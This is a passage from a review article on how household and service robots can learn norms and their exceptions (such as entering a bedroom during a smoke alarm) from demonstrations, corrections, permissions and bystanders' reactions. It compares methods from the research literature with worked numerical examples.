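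They tested the method in two simulations. In one, a robot waiter crosses a room on its way to the kitchen. It must go to the nearest guest who wants a drink or a snack, and otherwise keep away from guests. In the other, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should drive to a supply point only when the runner is taking a break there. Both tasks contain a norm with an exception, roughly "stay away from people unless they need you". For each task, a program that already followed the norms generated 500 demonstrations.

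The waiter came to behave like the demonstrator. The supply car helped the runner as often as the demonstrator did and seldom got in the way. With a single guest or supply point, three standard inverse-reinforcement-learning methods also learned to help every time, but two of them learned this exception better than the norm, since they never reduced how often they disturbed a runner who wanted to pass. As the number of guests or supply points grew, the new method's run time rose linearly, while that of the other three rose exponentially. Because of these run times, Guo and colleagues could compare their method with only one of the others, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, when there were five guests or five supply points. It coped with the party but did worse at the marathon.

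These exceptions were easy to observe because hungry guests and tired runners appeared often. A household will not supply hundreds of demonstrations that include smoke alarms. The method also assumes that the robot's actions do not influence the context. The alarm meets this condition, but Mara's answer does not, because the robot prompts it by knocking and asking to come in.

Making the scores add up to 1 creates another problem. If the doorbell rings and a norm about greeting visitors gets half the total score, the door norm's score must fall to half or less, and its penalty shrinks with it, even though nobody has given permission. The variant that uses only the highest-scoring reward function avoids this dilution, but it can follow only one norm at a time.

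### Giving norms a price

A soft constraint is one that people generally respect but sometimes break. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of a speed limit. The usual mathematical form, which appears in Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, gives each step a cost and sets a limit on the expected total:

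expected sum of costs ≤ d

If d is 0 and costs can't be negative, the constraint is hard. If d is larger, the demonstrator can commit some breaches and stay within the limit. The learner looks for costs that keep the demonstrations within the limit and make more rewarding behaviour exceed it, so a single breach in the demonstrations no longer rules out the rule.

But a limit on the total doesn't include when the breaches happened. Suppose residents enter a closed bedroom on 2 trips out of 100, both during alarms, and the robot learns a limit of 0.02 entries per trip. If the robot is penalized only for each step it walks, it will enter as often as the residents do, but on the trips where entering saves the most steps, whether or not there is an alarm.

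Giving each norm its own weight preserves more information about the occasion on which a norm gives way. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) infer such weights from behaviour. They write norms in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, Kasenberg (2018) explains that a norm's violation cost is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a record of behaviour for the rest to obey the norm, with later steps counting for less. The total cost of the behaviour is the sum of these violation costs, each multiplied by its norm's weight.

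A planner then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total. Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018). The inverse algorithm runs the planner repeatedly. Each time, it finds the best behaviour under its assumed weights, measures how far that is from the observed behaviour, and changes the weights to reduce the difference.

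Suppose the robot has two norms, "do not open a closed bedroom door" and "do not leave a sleeper unwarned during an alarm". Mara demonstrates opening the door during an alarm, which breaks the first norm for one time step. If she had stayed in the hallway, the sleeper would have gone unwarned for ten time steps. If we ignore the discount for later steps, this algorithm can infer from her choice only that the door norm weighs less than ten times as much as the warning norm, so the door norm could still be the heavier of the two.

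Someone also has to supply the second norm, because the inverse algorithm only finds weights for norms on the list it is given. If that list contains only the door norm, the best the algorithm can do with Mara's entry is lower that norm's weight in every situation. Kasenberg describes the algorithm but doesn't report how well it recovers weights.

### A pothole in the road

Logical rules offer a way to state the exception itself. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, combine a learner that explores by trial and error with inductive logic programming, a technique that finds general rules to cover given examples. Their system, SYMPLEX, repeats three steps:

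1. The exploring learner finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current rules. If that includes an action that no demonstrator took in the same state, the system marks the action as probably forbidden.
2. The rule learner generalizes from the marked actions to a readable rule.
3. The system subtracts a penalty from the reward of every action that the rule covers, and newer rules carry larger penalties.

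In a traffic simulator, the system learned that a car must not leave the road or enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations from a larger map in which a pothole blocks the road and the demonstrators drive round it. The system also learned a rule against driving into the pothole. Leaving the road still carried a penalty, but a smaller one, so the car drove off the road to pass the pothole and reached its goal, whereas hard constraints would have left it stuck.

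Deane and Ray call the learned rules defeasible, meaning that other rules can override them. In the pothole case, however, the system kept the road rule unchanged and learned a second prohibition with a higher penalty, rather than rewriting the rule as "stay on the road unless there is a pothole ahead". The difference matters whenever the car has another reason to leave the road.

Suppose the car loses 5 points for leaving the road and 20 for hitting the pothole. It rightly leaves the road to avoid the pothole. It would also cut across a lawn to save 6 points, because that outweighs the 5-point penalty. Raising the penalty for leaving the road to 10 would prevent this, but the car would still take an off-road shortcut that saved 12. The table compares both penalties with a learner that treats the road rule as absolute except at potholes.

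| Situation | Gain from leaving the road | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 | Exception for potholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep pothole | 20 | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Shortcut across a lawn | 6 | leaves | stays | stays |
| Longer shortcut | 12 | leaves | leaves | stays |
| Shallow pothole | 4 | stays | stays | leaves |

A single penalty for leaving the road gives the same results as the exception only if every good reason to leave is worth more than every bad one. Here, avoiding the shallow pothole is worth less than taking either shortcut, so no penalty gets all four rows right. In the household example, a robot that goes in during alarms because warning a sleeper is worth 20 points would also go in on a quiet afternoon if that saved it a long enough walk with the laundry.

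A penalty for each step off the road makes a car return to the road as soon as it can, whereas a car with a carelessly worded exception might stay on the grass. Penalties also let a robot decide what to do when two norms conflict in a way that nobody foresaw. They are a reasonable fallback for conflicts, but a poor way to store an exception that people have shown the robot.

SYMPLEX could in principle learn the true exception. A person can help its rule learner by rejecting "stay on the road" when the system first proposes it, or by supplying an example that points towards a rule mentioning potholes. Deane and Ray describe this possibility but don't test it. The evidence for the system as a whole is thin, since their extended abstract presents only a few learned rules and one illustrated detour. It doesn't report the number of demonstrations, the rate of violations or a measured comparison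 with another method. It also doesn't cover the case where the car meets the pothole first and learns the road rule afterwards. Since newer rules carry larger penalties, the road rule might then outrank the pothole rule, and the car would drive into the hole.

### Tom's taste or the household's rule

All of these methods depend on knowing what the demonstrator wants. If Tom avoids the bedroom because he dislikes Mara's perfume, a robot that is built to assume he cares only about the number of steps will mistake his taste for a rule. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has the opposite weakness, because it can explain any detour by a dislike of the shorter route, without inferring a rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that even when the reward is known, different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually choose the smallest set, but this preference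 for simplicity doesn't come from the data.

Watching several people with different tastes should help, because a rule applies to all of them and one person's dislike of perfume does not. Shah and colleagues assume that demonstrators fall into a few types, which have different rewards but share the same hard constraints. Their method alternates between estimating which type produced each demonstration and re-estimating the rewards and constraints. In their simulation, ten routes came from a walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, and neither could enter water. On a five-by-five grid, the method's mean squared error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

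Separating the two walkers seems to have contributed little to that result. Over 50 repetitions, the error was 0.023 when the method allowed for two types of walker and 0.027 when it treated everyone as one type, a difference much smaller than the variation between repetitions. The method also marked as forbidden some dry tiles that neither walker had happened to visit.

The greater obstacle to learning exceptions is that Shah and colleagues consider forbidding only states that no demonstrator entered. Mara's visits to her own bedroom would therefore allow the robot to enter it too, and the method cannot learn a constraint that people sometimes break.

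### Learning without opening the door

A robot could learn more by trying actions that nobody demonstrates, but in a bedroom that means breaking the rule to learn it. Some methods avoid new experiments by using old recordings that may include violations, but recordings of violations are hard to collect safely.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe a learner that generates alternatives to demonstrated behaviour. It randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and predicts the outcome with a model of movement learned from the same demonstrations. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the original, including the estimated reward still to come, the learner treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. A short proof justifies this on the assumption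 that the demonstrator always takes the best permitted route. A better alternative must then break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas that this method predicted had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest earlier method reached 0.43, although it also had recordings that could contain violations. On five harder tasks with simulated robot bodies, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than that earlier method.

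This would be useful for a household robot, which could learn the door rule without touching a door. But the proof has two weaknesses. It shows that an imagined route breaks a constraint somewhere, but not where. It also holds only if the demonstrator never overlooks a better option. A guest who doesn't know that Mara's bedroom has a second door will also carry the laundry round by the hallway, and the robot would mistake the guest's ignorance for evidence of a rule.

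Neither observation nor imagination settles what to do in a situation that no demonstration resembles, such as the household's first smoke alarm. Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that a learner that regards everything unfamiliar as unsafe does too little, while one that follows the reward walks into danger. In an unfamiliar state, their algorithm, SafeQIL, discourages the learner from valuing an action more highly than the demonstrated action in the most similar familiar state. It also rewards finding a way back to familiar states, and it does all this without trying to recover the constraints. This is sensible for a robot that has strayed off course. But during a first alarm, the most similar familiar state is probably the same hallway with the alarm silent, where everyone walks past the door, so the comparison gives the robot no reason to go in.

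### Permissions given earlier

Some permissions depend on past events. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a robot carer that should give care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each time step, the patient gave consent with probability 0.1 and withdrew it with probability 0.1. The robot's state recorded any signal given at that moment and whether the robot had just provided care, but not which signal the patient had last given. The researchers gave a standard inverse-reinforcement-learning method 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and repeated the experiment 500 times. In every trial, the resulting robot acted wrongly on between 30% and 70% of the steps, compared with about 50% for a robot choosing at random.

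Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to missing memory, but the form of the reward also contributed. The learner attached rewards only to states, and the robot's action affected nothing in the next state except the record of care. The advantage of giving care was therefore the same in every state, so the best policy could only be to give care always or never. With a reward that also depended on the action, the robot could have learned to repeat its last action until a new signal came. That solution wouldn't work for Mara, who might say at breakfast that the robot may go in if the alarm sounds today. When the alarm sounds, the robot's last action won't show whether she gave permission.

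Kasenberg and colleagues search for a formula in temporal logic that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. They prefer this to adding the standing permission to the state, because adding it would require designers to know in advance which past events matter, which they say comes close to knowing the norm already. A computer can translate such a formula into a small machine that stores exactly the information about the past needed to check the formula.

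Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, search for such formulas in robot tasks. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates candidate formulas, while a second learner is trained to maximize reward under the best formula so far. A formula scores well if it forbids much of what the second learner did in earlier rounds, but scores zero if any demonstration violates it. On four simulated tasks, the method violated the true constraints less than the methods it was compared with. A learned rule also transferred to a real robot arm that pushes a peg into a shallow hole.

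A plain ban on opening the door would still fail at the first alarm entry, but this logic can express a ban with an exception. It can do so in more than one way:

- Do not open the door until the alarm has sounded.
- At every moment, do not open the door unless the alarm is sounding.

Both fit any demonstration that ends while the alarm is still sounding. Under the first, a single alarm lifts the ban for good, so the robot would be allowed to carry the laundry through Mara's bedroom from the next morning on. To tell the two apart, the robot has to see Tom take the long way round again after the alarm has stopped.

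## How should a robot learn from a correction or a permission?

A demonstration leaves the robot to guess why Tom took the long way round. A correction comes just as the robot is about to go wrong, and people often include part of the reason. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, give the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The sentence conveys three things:

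- The mug belongs to Casey.
- The robot must not pick up this mug.
- The robot must not pick it up because it belongs to Casey.

The first is a fact that may also matter to other rules, such as one about throwing things away. The second is a ban on one act, and the third is a general rule that covers everything Casey owns. The robot needs the rule as well as the ban, or it will reach for Casey's next mug, and it needs the fact to know which mugs the rule protects. Mara's "go in" is harder to learn from because she only permitted one act and left the robot to work out the fact and the rule behind it.

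Tan and colleagues built a system that separately stores a list of rules, a database of permissions for single objects, and a table of the probabilities that each person owns each object. Its rules can only forbid actions, and any action that no rule forbids is allowed, so adding an exception to a rule can only narrow what the rule forbids.

### Carving an exception out of a ban

The system has four procedures, one for each kind of thing a person might tell it.

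1. If someone forbids an act on one object, the system starts with a ban that has no conditions. It adds conditions until the ban covers as few allowed cases as possible while still covering the new one, and keeps the result if it is accurate enough.
2. If someone allows an act on one object, the system finds every rule that forbids it. It adds conditions to a copy of the rule until the copy covers as few forbidden cases as possible while still covering the allowed one. It then subtracts the copy from the original rule.
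3. If someone states a general ban, the system narrows it to avoid cases it knows to be allowed, then adds it to the list.
4. If someone states a general permission, the system narrows it to avoid cases it knows to be forbidden, then subtracts it from every existing rule.

The second procedure is the one that creates exceptions. Suppose the robot has the door rule and remembers two forbidden cases, Mara's door on a quiet evening and Tom's door on a quiet afternoon. One evening the alarm sounds and Mara sends the robot into her room. These are some of the copies it could subtract:

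| Copy of the rule | Forbidden cases it covers |
|---|---|
| Closed bedroom door | 2 |
| Closed bedroom door in the evening | 1 |
| Mara's closed bedroom door | 1 |
| Closed bedroom door during an alarm | 0 |

The last copy wins, and subtracting it leaves "do not open a closed bedroom door when the alarm is silent".

If the robot remembered no forbidden cases, all four copies would score 0, including the first, the whole rule, so the robot could not use the score to choose an exception over a repeal. This could easily happen in a household that stated the rule on the first day and never had to enforce it. In their later tests, Tan and colleagues had the system add its own uncorrected decisions to the database. A robot that had passed a few closed doors without anyone complaining would then have forbidden cases to compare.

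In the third and fourth procedures, Tan and colleagues follow the philosopher Paul Grice in assuming that speakers leave out details that the context supplies, but don't say something specific when they mean something more general. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff". The system therefore narrows what people tell it and never widens it. If Mara says "you may open my door in a fire", the robot will not extend this to Tom's door, even if she would want it to.

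### A permission for one door

The robot checks the database of single permissions before it acts. This database is useful for exceptions that follow no rule. For example, a robot might be allowed to handle everything Blake owns except a favourite pencil.

Each entry contains an action and an object but no context. After the alarm, the entry would read "opening Mara's door: allowed", and it would still read that way on a quiet afternoon. The permission doesn't extend to Tom's door, but it isn't limited to alarms either. Tan and colleagues leave norms that depend on time, such as those about borrowing, to future work. A household version would at least have to record whether the alarm was sounding.

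### Doubting the rule or doubting the facts

When an instruction conflicts with the rules, either a rule is wrong or the robot is mistaken about a fact. Tan and colleagues use a simple test. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with what the rules predict, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership, using Bayes' rule:

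P(owned, given the ban) = P(ban, if owned) × P(owned) ÷ P(ban)

Suppose the robot assigns a 0.25 probability to a cup belonging to Alexis, the only person around, and its only relevant rule forbids throwing away things that someone owns. Before anyone speaks, the probability that throwing the cup away is forbidden is also 0.25. If Alexis says not to throw it away, the probability that she owns it becomes 1 × 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1. If the cup were red and another rule forbade throwing away red things, throwing it away would be forbidden whoever owned it, so her correction would leave the probability that she owns it at 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.25.

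This test works better for learning ownership than for learning exceptions. Suppose people have given the robot 19 permissions that agree with its rules, and then Mara sends it into her room during an alarm. Only 5% of the 20 permissions now conflict with the rules, so the robot keeps the door rule unchanged and, if it had only guessed that the room was hers, may start to doubt that guess instead. The share rises to 9.5% after a second alarm and 13.6% after a third, and the robot reconsiders the rule only after the third. A new robot that had received only five permissions would reconsider at the first alarm. So the better the household has taught the robot, the longer it takes to learn a rare exception, although rare exceptions are most of what it still has to learn.

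Tan and colleagues describe the test as a stopgap. They would have preferred to weigh rules and facts together, but had no principled prior over rules. A grammar like Cranefield and Dhiman's could supply that prior.

### Twenty blocks and three owners

In simulation, Tan and colleagues gave the system 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five blocks had no owner. The system had to learn not to throw away anything with an owner, not to pick up the second person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. The table shows the share of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

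| | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| Owners known with 40% to 80% certainty | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.761 |

A robot that allowed everything would score 0.583, and one that always forbade throwing things away but always allowed the other two acts would score about 0.75. The learned rules' score of 0.761 is only slightly better. They look better on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall, scoring 0.52 compared with about 0.29 for the second strategy. Tan and colleagues read the learned rules and found that they generally had the right meaning if the owners were known and at least half the permissions were available. With less information, the rules often differed considerably from the real ones.

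The researchers also asked the system to clear all the blocks without knowing the rules, and corrected each mistake. On average, it made 6.30 mistakes when collecting the blocks, where a robot that allowed everything would have made 8.75, and 6.32 when throwing them away, where that robot would have made 15. These are good results for a system that began with no norms, but none of the three bans had an exception, so the experiments don't show how well the system would learn one.

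Tan and colleagues also filmed the system running on a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. When someone said "No Baxter, that's mine!" as the robot was throwing away a red object, it treated the sentence as a fact, a ban and a rule at once, and left the speaker's other red objects alone. It later refused a second user's request to throw away one of the first speaker's objects, but complied when the second user claimed to be the sole owner. Tom could similarly get to his charger by telling the robot that Mara's room is his.

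### Asking which difference matters

Tan and colleagues' system chooses a condition by counting remembered cases. With only one forbidden case to compare, several conditions will often tie. Ripple-down rules, a method that grew out of medical laboratories in the 1980s, have a person choose instead. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains that experts rarely describe how they reach a conclusion, but can easily justify one when they have a case in front of them. The method makes use of this:

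1. The system applies a rule, then checks for exceptions below it. The last rule that fits gives the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the expert supplies the right one.
3. The system retrieves the case for which someone originally wrote the rule, known as its cornerstone case.
4. The expert names a feature that separates the new case from the cornerstone case.
5. The system adds an exception with that feature as its condition, and the new case becomes the exception's own cornerstone case.

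For the bedroom door, the result could be:

- If a bedroom door is closed, do not open it. (Cornerstone case: Mara's door, Monday evening, alarm silent.)
  - Except if the alarm is sounding: you may open it. (Cornerstone case: Mara's door, Tuesday evening, alarm sounding.)

"Evening" cannot be the condition on its own, because both cases share it. The *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) state this restriction. It would have kept the earlier Bayesian learner, whose grammar had no word for the alarm, from inferring an exception for evenings. If this robot had no alarm sensor either, Mara would at least notice that the alarm was missing from the features it offered her.

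In the purest versions of the method, nobody ever changes or deletes a rule. An exception affects only the cases that reach it through its parent rule, and the parent's cornerstone case keeps its old answer. *Paul Compton's home page* describes the aim as making each change without degrading what the system could already do. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. When the robot walks in on Mara during a smoke alarm test, she can add "except if this is a test: do not open it" below the alarm exception.

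When two rules forbid the same act, both need the exception. If the robot also has a rule against disturbing people who are asleep, an exception to the door rule alone will leave it in the hallway. Richards describes commercial versions that automatically copy a correction to every rule that would repeat the mistake.

Ripple-down rules have a longer record of practical use than any other method discussed so far. Richards reports that by 2009 one commercial system had processed about 30 million patient reports, and 14 laboratories had used it to build about 100 rule collections. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute, even in collections with thousands of rules. Experts usually needed two or three cases to make a rule precise enough. But these experts were pathologists, who knew which features mattered and corrected reports as part of their job. Even for them, the list of differences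 between two cases could become too long to review, and many later systems stopped showing it. A resident woken by a smoke alarm would be even less willing to review such a list.

Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, used the method to teach simulated emergency services what to do after an earthquake. In a small test city with three agents, the trainer taught the system to clear a blocked road only if an agent had asked for it. On a map of Kobe with 90 agents, the trainer extended the rule to roads with trapped civilians. The rules then worked on a map of Montreal without further changes. In preliminary results, the system could manage at least ten times as many goals as the earlier version, whose rules programmers had written by hand, but this doesn't show whether the agents rescued more people. For a household robot, the more useful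 result is that a few corrections carried over to a new place.

The trainer often notices a mistake some time after it happens, so their system can also rewind the simulation and attach the correction to the moment of the mistake. A household robot would similarly need to remember earlier scenes. By the time Mara shouts "not in there!", the door is open and the robot is standing on the carpet, so it couldn't learn a rule about closed doors from the current scene alone.

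### One feature for each push

Some people correct a robot by pushing its arm. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat a push as evidence about the reward that the person has in mind. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how close a cup stays to the table. The robot estimates from the push which path the person wanted and then adjusts its weights:

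new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the person's path − feature on the robot's path)

where α sets how far one correction moves the weights. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and this formula learns from both changes. The researchers therefore tried a second version, which Bajcsy and others had introduced in 2018. It updates only the feature that changed most and ignores the rest of the push.

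A study compared the two versions by having 12 people correct a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm held the cup too high in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in the other. When both features needed correcting, the one-feature version learned weights closer to the intended ones. When only the height needed correcting, it better preserved the correct weight on the angle but learned the weight on height less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. Participants spent about the same time and force correcting each version. Eleven of them had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told all of them how each version learned, which probably helped them correct it.

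Ignoring accidental changes is a sensible way to limit a correction, but it doesn't find the scope of a permission. Suppose the robot has two features, "opened a closed bedroom door", with a weight of −4.4, and "opened a closed bedroom door during an alarm", with a weight of 0. As before, looking into a room is worth 2.2 points. When Mara steers the robot in during an alarm, both features rise from 0 to 1, so neither changes most. With α = 1, the outcome depends on which weights the robot updates:

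| Weights updated | Corrections until it enters during alarms | Penalty left on ordinary days | Would it enter for 2.2 points on an ordinary day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2.4 | No, but only just |
| Only the alarm feature | 3 | 4.4 | No |
| Only the general feature | 3 | 1.4 | Yes |

In the last row, three permitted entries have turned into a general permission. A robot could avoid this by assigning a probability to each of several possible scopes until it had evidence to choose between them.

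### Telling the robot what to do and judging what it did

Residents can also teach by instruction ("leave the door") or by evaluation ("that was wrong"). In a simulated healthcare setting, *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* found that 89.5% of participants used both when teaching a robot its norms. They switched between the two depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it seemed to be learning. Most learning systems accept only one.

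An instruction specifies which action to take, while an evaluation concerns only the action the robot tried. If the robot can open the door, knock or wait, "knock" settles what to do, but "bad robot" after it opens the door leaves both knocking and waiting as possibilities. Evaluation has an advantage with permissions, though, because "go in" doesn't reveal whether entering is a duty or whether staying outside would also have been acceptable. If Mara approves when the robot enters during one alarm and doesn't mind when it stays outside during another, the robot can tell that entering is optional.

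*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) combines instructive and evaluative feedback in one algorithm. It represents a set of context-specific norms as a reward function and looks for the function whose resulting behaviour is most likely to satisfy the teacher's norms. In a simulated grid of rooms, a robot that learned from both kinds of feedback reached its goal with few violations. It learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on how it moved through each one. Room-level feedback should suit the door rule, which is about rooms rather than individual steps. But "this bedroom is fine" doesn't mention the alarm, so the teacher would also need a way to describe the circumstances. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and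 colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach with explicit instructions and numerical ratings.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) points out that different kinds of feedback can complement each other but may also have their own biases. Adding more kinds therefore does not automatically make learning more reliable. For example, if a resident gives instructions only when the robot struggles, the record will contain many commands for hard cases and hardly any for easy ones.

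### Wrong grip or wrong room

The corrections so far have concerned what the robot may do or how somebody wants it done, but people also correct a robot because it is clumsy. If Tom moves the robot's hand because it is turning a door handle the wrong way, he is correcting a skill, and he doesn't mind the robot opening the door. Mara is correcting a norm when she takes its hand off the handle because she sleeps in that room most afternoons, and the robot would still be wrong to open the door if it turned the handle skilfully.

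A correction and a permission should have different effects. A correction can teach the robot a better way to turn a handle, which is useful in any house at any hour, and a guest can teach it as well as Mara can. A permission can lift the door rule, which belongs to one household and has exceptions, but a guest has no authority to give that permission.

Some corrections should affect only the current task. MIT EECS's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes a recent system that lets users steer a robot while it works, without retraining it. This suits a robot that misses a box because the shelf is at an unfamiliar angle. It would not be enough for a norm, because Mara would have to stop the robot at her door every day. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) also distinguishes controls that temporarily redirect a robot from methods that change its long-term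 behaviour.

A robot that mistakes a norm correction for a skill correction will come back and open the door more gently. A robot that mistakes a skill correction for a norm correction will stop opening doors it should open, which could be dangerous during an alarm. Suppose Mara sends the robot in and Tom grabs its hand because it is turning the handle the wrong way. If the robot takes this as a ban, it will cancel the permission Mara gave a few seconds earlier.

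Tracking uncertainty does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that robots usually estimate which of their hypotheses is correct, without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong. A robot whose only features are speed, grip and distance will explain Mara's push using those three, however badly the explanation fits.

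It is easier to have the person say which kind of correction they mean. Malle and colleagues propose a training game for their nurse robot in which the teacher picks a type for each correction. The game takes place in a simulation, where mistakes are harmless. They have not yet tested the full design. At a real door, the robot could ask "Should I open it differently, or leave it closed?", though during a fire it would need to ask quickly.

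## What does a violation teach, and what does blame or silence add?

A robot can also learn by watching residents correct each other, without making a mistake itself. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds and Tom walks into Mara's bedroom while she is in the hallway. If she rebuked him, that would suggest the door rule holds during alarms too, but her silence would be harder to interpret.

### Learning from routes and reactions

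Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, describe a learner that uses both what people do and how others react to it. (Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar-based search is its successor.) People travel through a network of places. Each candidate norm requires or forbids a visit to one place, either on every journey or only after the traveller has passed some other place. The learner compares each candidate with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. It starts at odds of 0.5 to 1 for each candidate, and after every journey it multiplies these odds by

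P(journey | candidate norm) ÷ P(journey | no norm)

Odds are convenient because candidate norms can overlap. If the only routes from a to d go through b or c, then "don't go to b after a" and "go to c after a" are equivalent. Ordinary Bayesian updating requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, but the odds of one candidate against "no norm" depend only on those two hypotheses.

A journey provides evidence through its route and through any reactions along the way. For the route, the learner assumes that most travellers choose at random among the routes that obey the norm, while the rest choose among all routes. For reactions, it uses three probabilities:

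- p_obs, the probability that somebody sees a violation
- p_sanc, the probability that somebody who sees a violation reacts to it
- p_pun, the probability that somebody reacts for a reason unrelated to any norm, such as spite

These give the likelihood of a reaction at each step of the journey.

| | Somebody reacts | Nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) |
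| The step doesn't break it | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

The learner only has to recognise that somebody is displeased. It doesn't have to know which norm the reaction is about, or even whether it is about a norm.

Cranefield and colleagues tested this on a random network of 35 places with seven norms, and repeated each test 50 times. They set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01. The learner adopted the candidates with the highest odds, even if "no norm" was more probable, and then planned its own journeys. The researchers compared it with an earlier method that learned only from reactions and with another that assumed travellers mostly comply. The table gives each method's precision and recall, again measured by behaviour, after 20 observed journeys.

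| How often travellers ignored the norms | Routes and reactions | Reactions only | Assumes compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods inferred so many norms that they ruled out almost every permitted journey. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the true norms came from its own list of candidates. Its precision is also modest, since roughly four in ten of its journeys still broke a norm. It is unclear how much the reactions contributed. According to the paper's conclusion, they improved recall, but in the test with 30% violations they improved precision and reduced recall.

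### One rebuke and nine silences

None of these candidate norms had an exception, but the same likelihoods can be used to assess whether a norm has one. Suppose, with invented values, that somebody sees half of all forbidden entries (p_obs = 0.5), a witness objects to 60% of those (p_sanc = 0.6), and people rebuke each other for no good reason 1% of the time (p_pun = 0.01). Tom goes into the bedroom during an alarm, which breaks the norm unless the alarm creates an exception.

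| What follows | Likelihood if there is an exception | Likelihood if the rule binds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.99 | 0.99 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.693 | 1.4 to 1 for the exception |
| A rebuke | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.307 | 31 to 1 for the binding rule |

Silence is weak evidence because forbidden entries usually draw no comment either. The robot needs nine silences to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the exception, since eight give 17 to 1 and nine give 25 to 1. It needs ten to cancel a single rebuke. With Cranefield and colleagues' settings, one silence would favor the exception by 50 to 1 and one rebuke would count against it by 98 to 1, but only because those settings assume that almost every violation has a witness who objects.

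The robot can interpret silence better if it notices who is present. If it knows that Mara saw Tom go in, p_obs is 1 and her silence is evidence of 2.5 to 1, so four such silences are enough to reach 20 to 1. If the house was otherwise empty, the silence is not evidence.

These figures count only the reactions, but Tom's entry is also evidence. Suppose he can go through the bedroom or round by the hallway, and 90% of people comply with norms. By the route formula, he enters with probability 0.5 if there is an exception and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if there isn't, so his entry favours the exception by 10 to 1. Entry and silence together favour the exception by 14 to 1, while entry and a rebuke together favour the binding rule by about 3 to 1.

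As before, observations made only during alarms can't distinguish the exception from "no rule in force", but a rebuke on an ordinary day can. If Mara rebukes Tom for going in when the alarm is silent, the rebuke counts 31 to 1 against "no rule" and leaves the odds of an alarm exception unchanged.

### How people read a bystander's objection

People's beliefs move in the same directions. In Tan and Ong's scenes with the tray and the litter, a bystander's silence lowered participants' belief in the norm, and an objection raised it.

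Tan and Ong asked what theory of norms lies behind such judgments. In the model they preferred, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly, for instance through fear of disapproval. One rival model assumed that norms don't affect what people want, and another that norms affect actions only by changing what people want. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments.

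| Model | Tray | Litter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms affect wants and actions (preferred) | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Norms affect only actions | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Norms affect only wants | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Wants, with no norms at all | 0.944 | 0.772 | – |
| Norms, with no wants | 0.384 | 0.461 | – |

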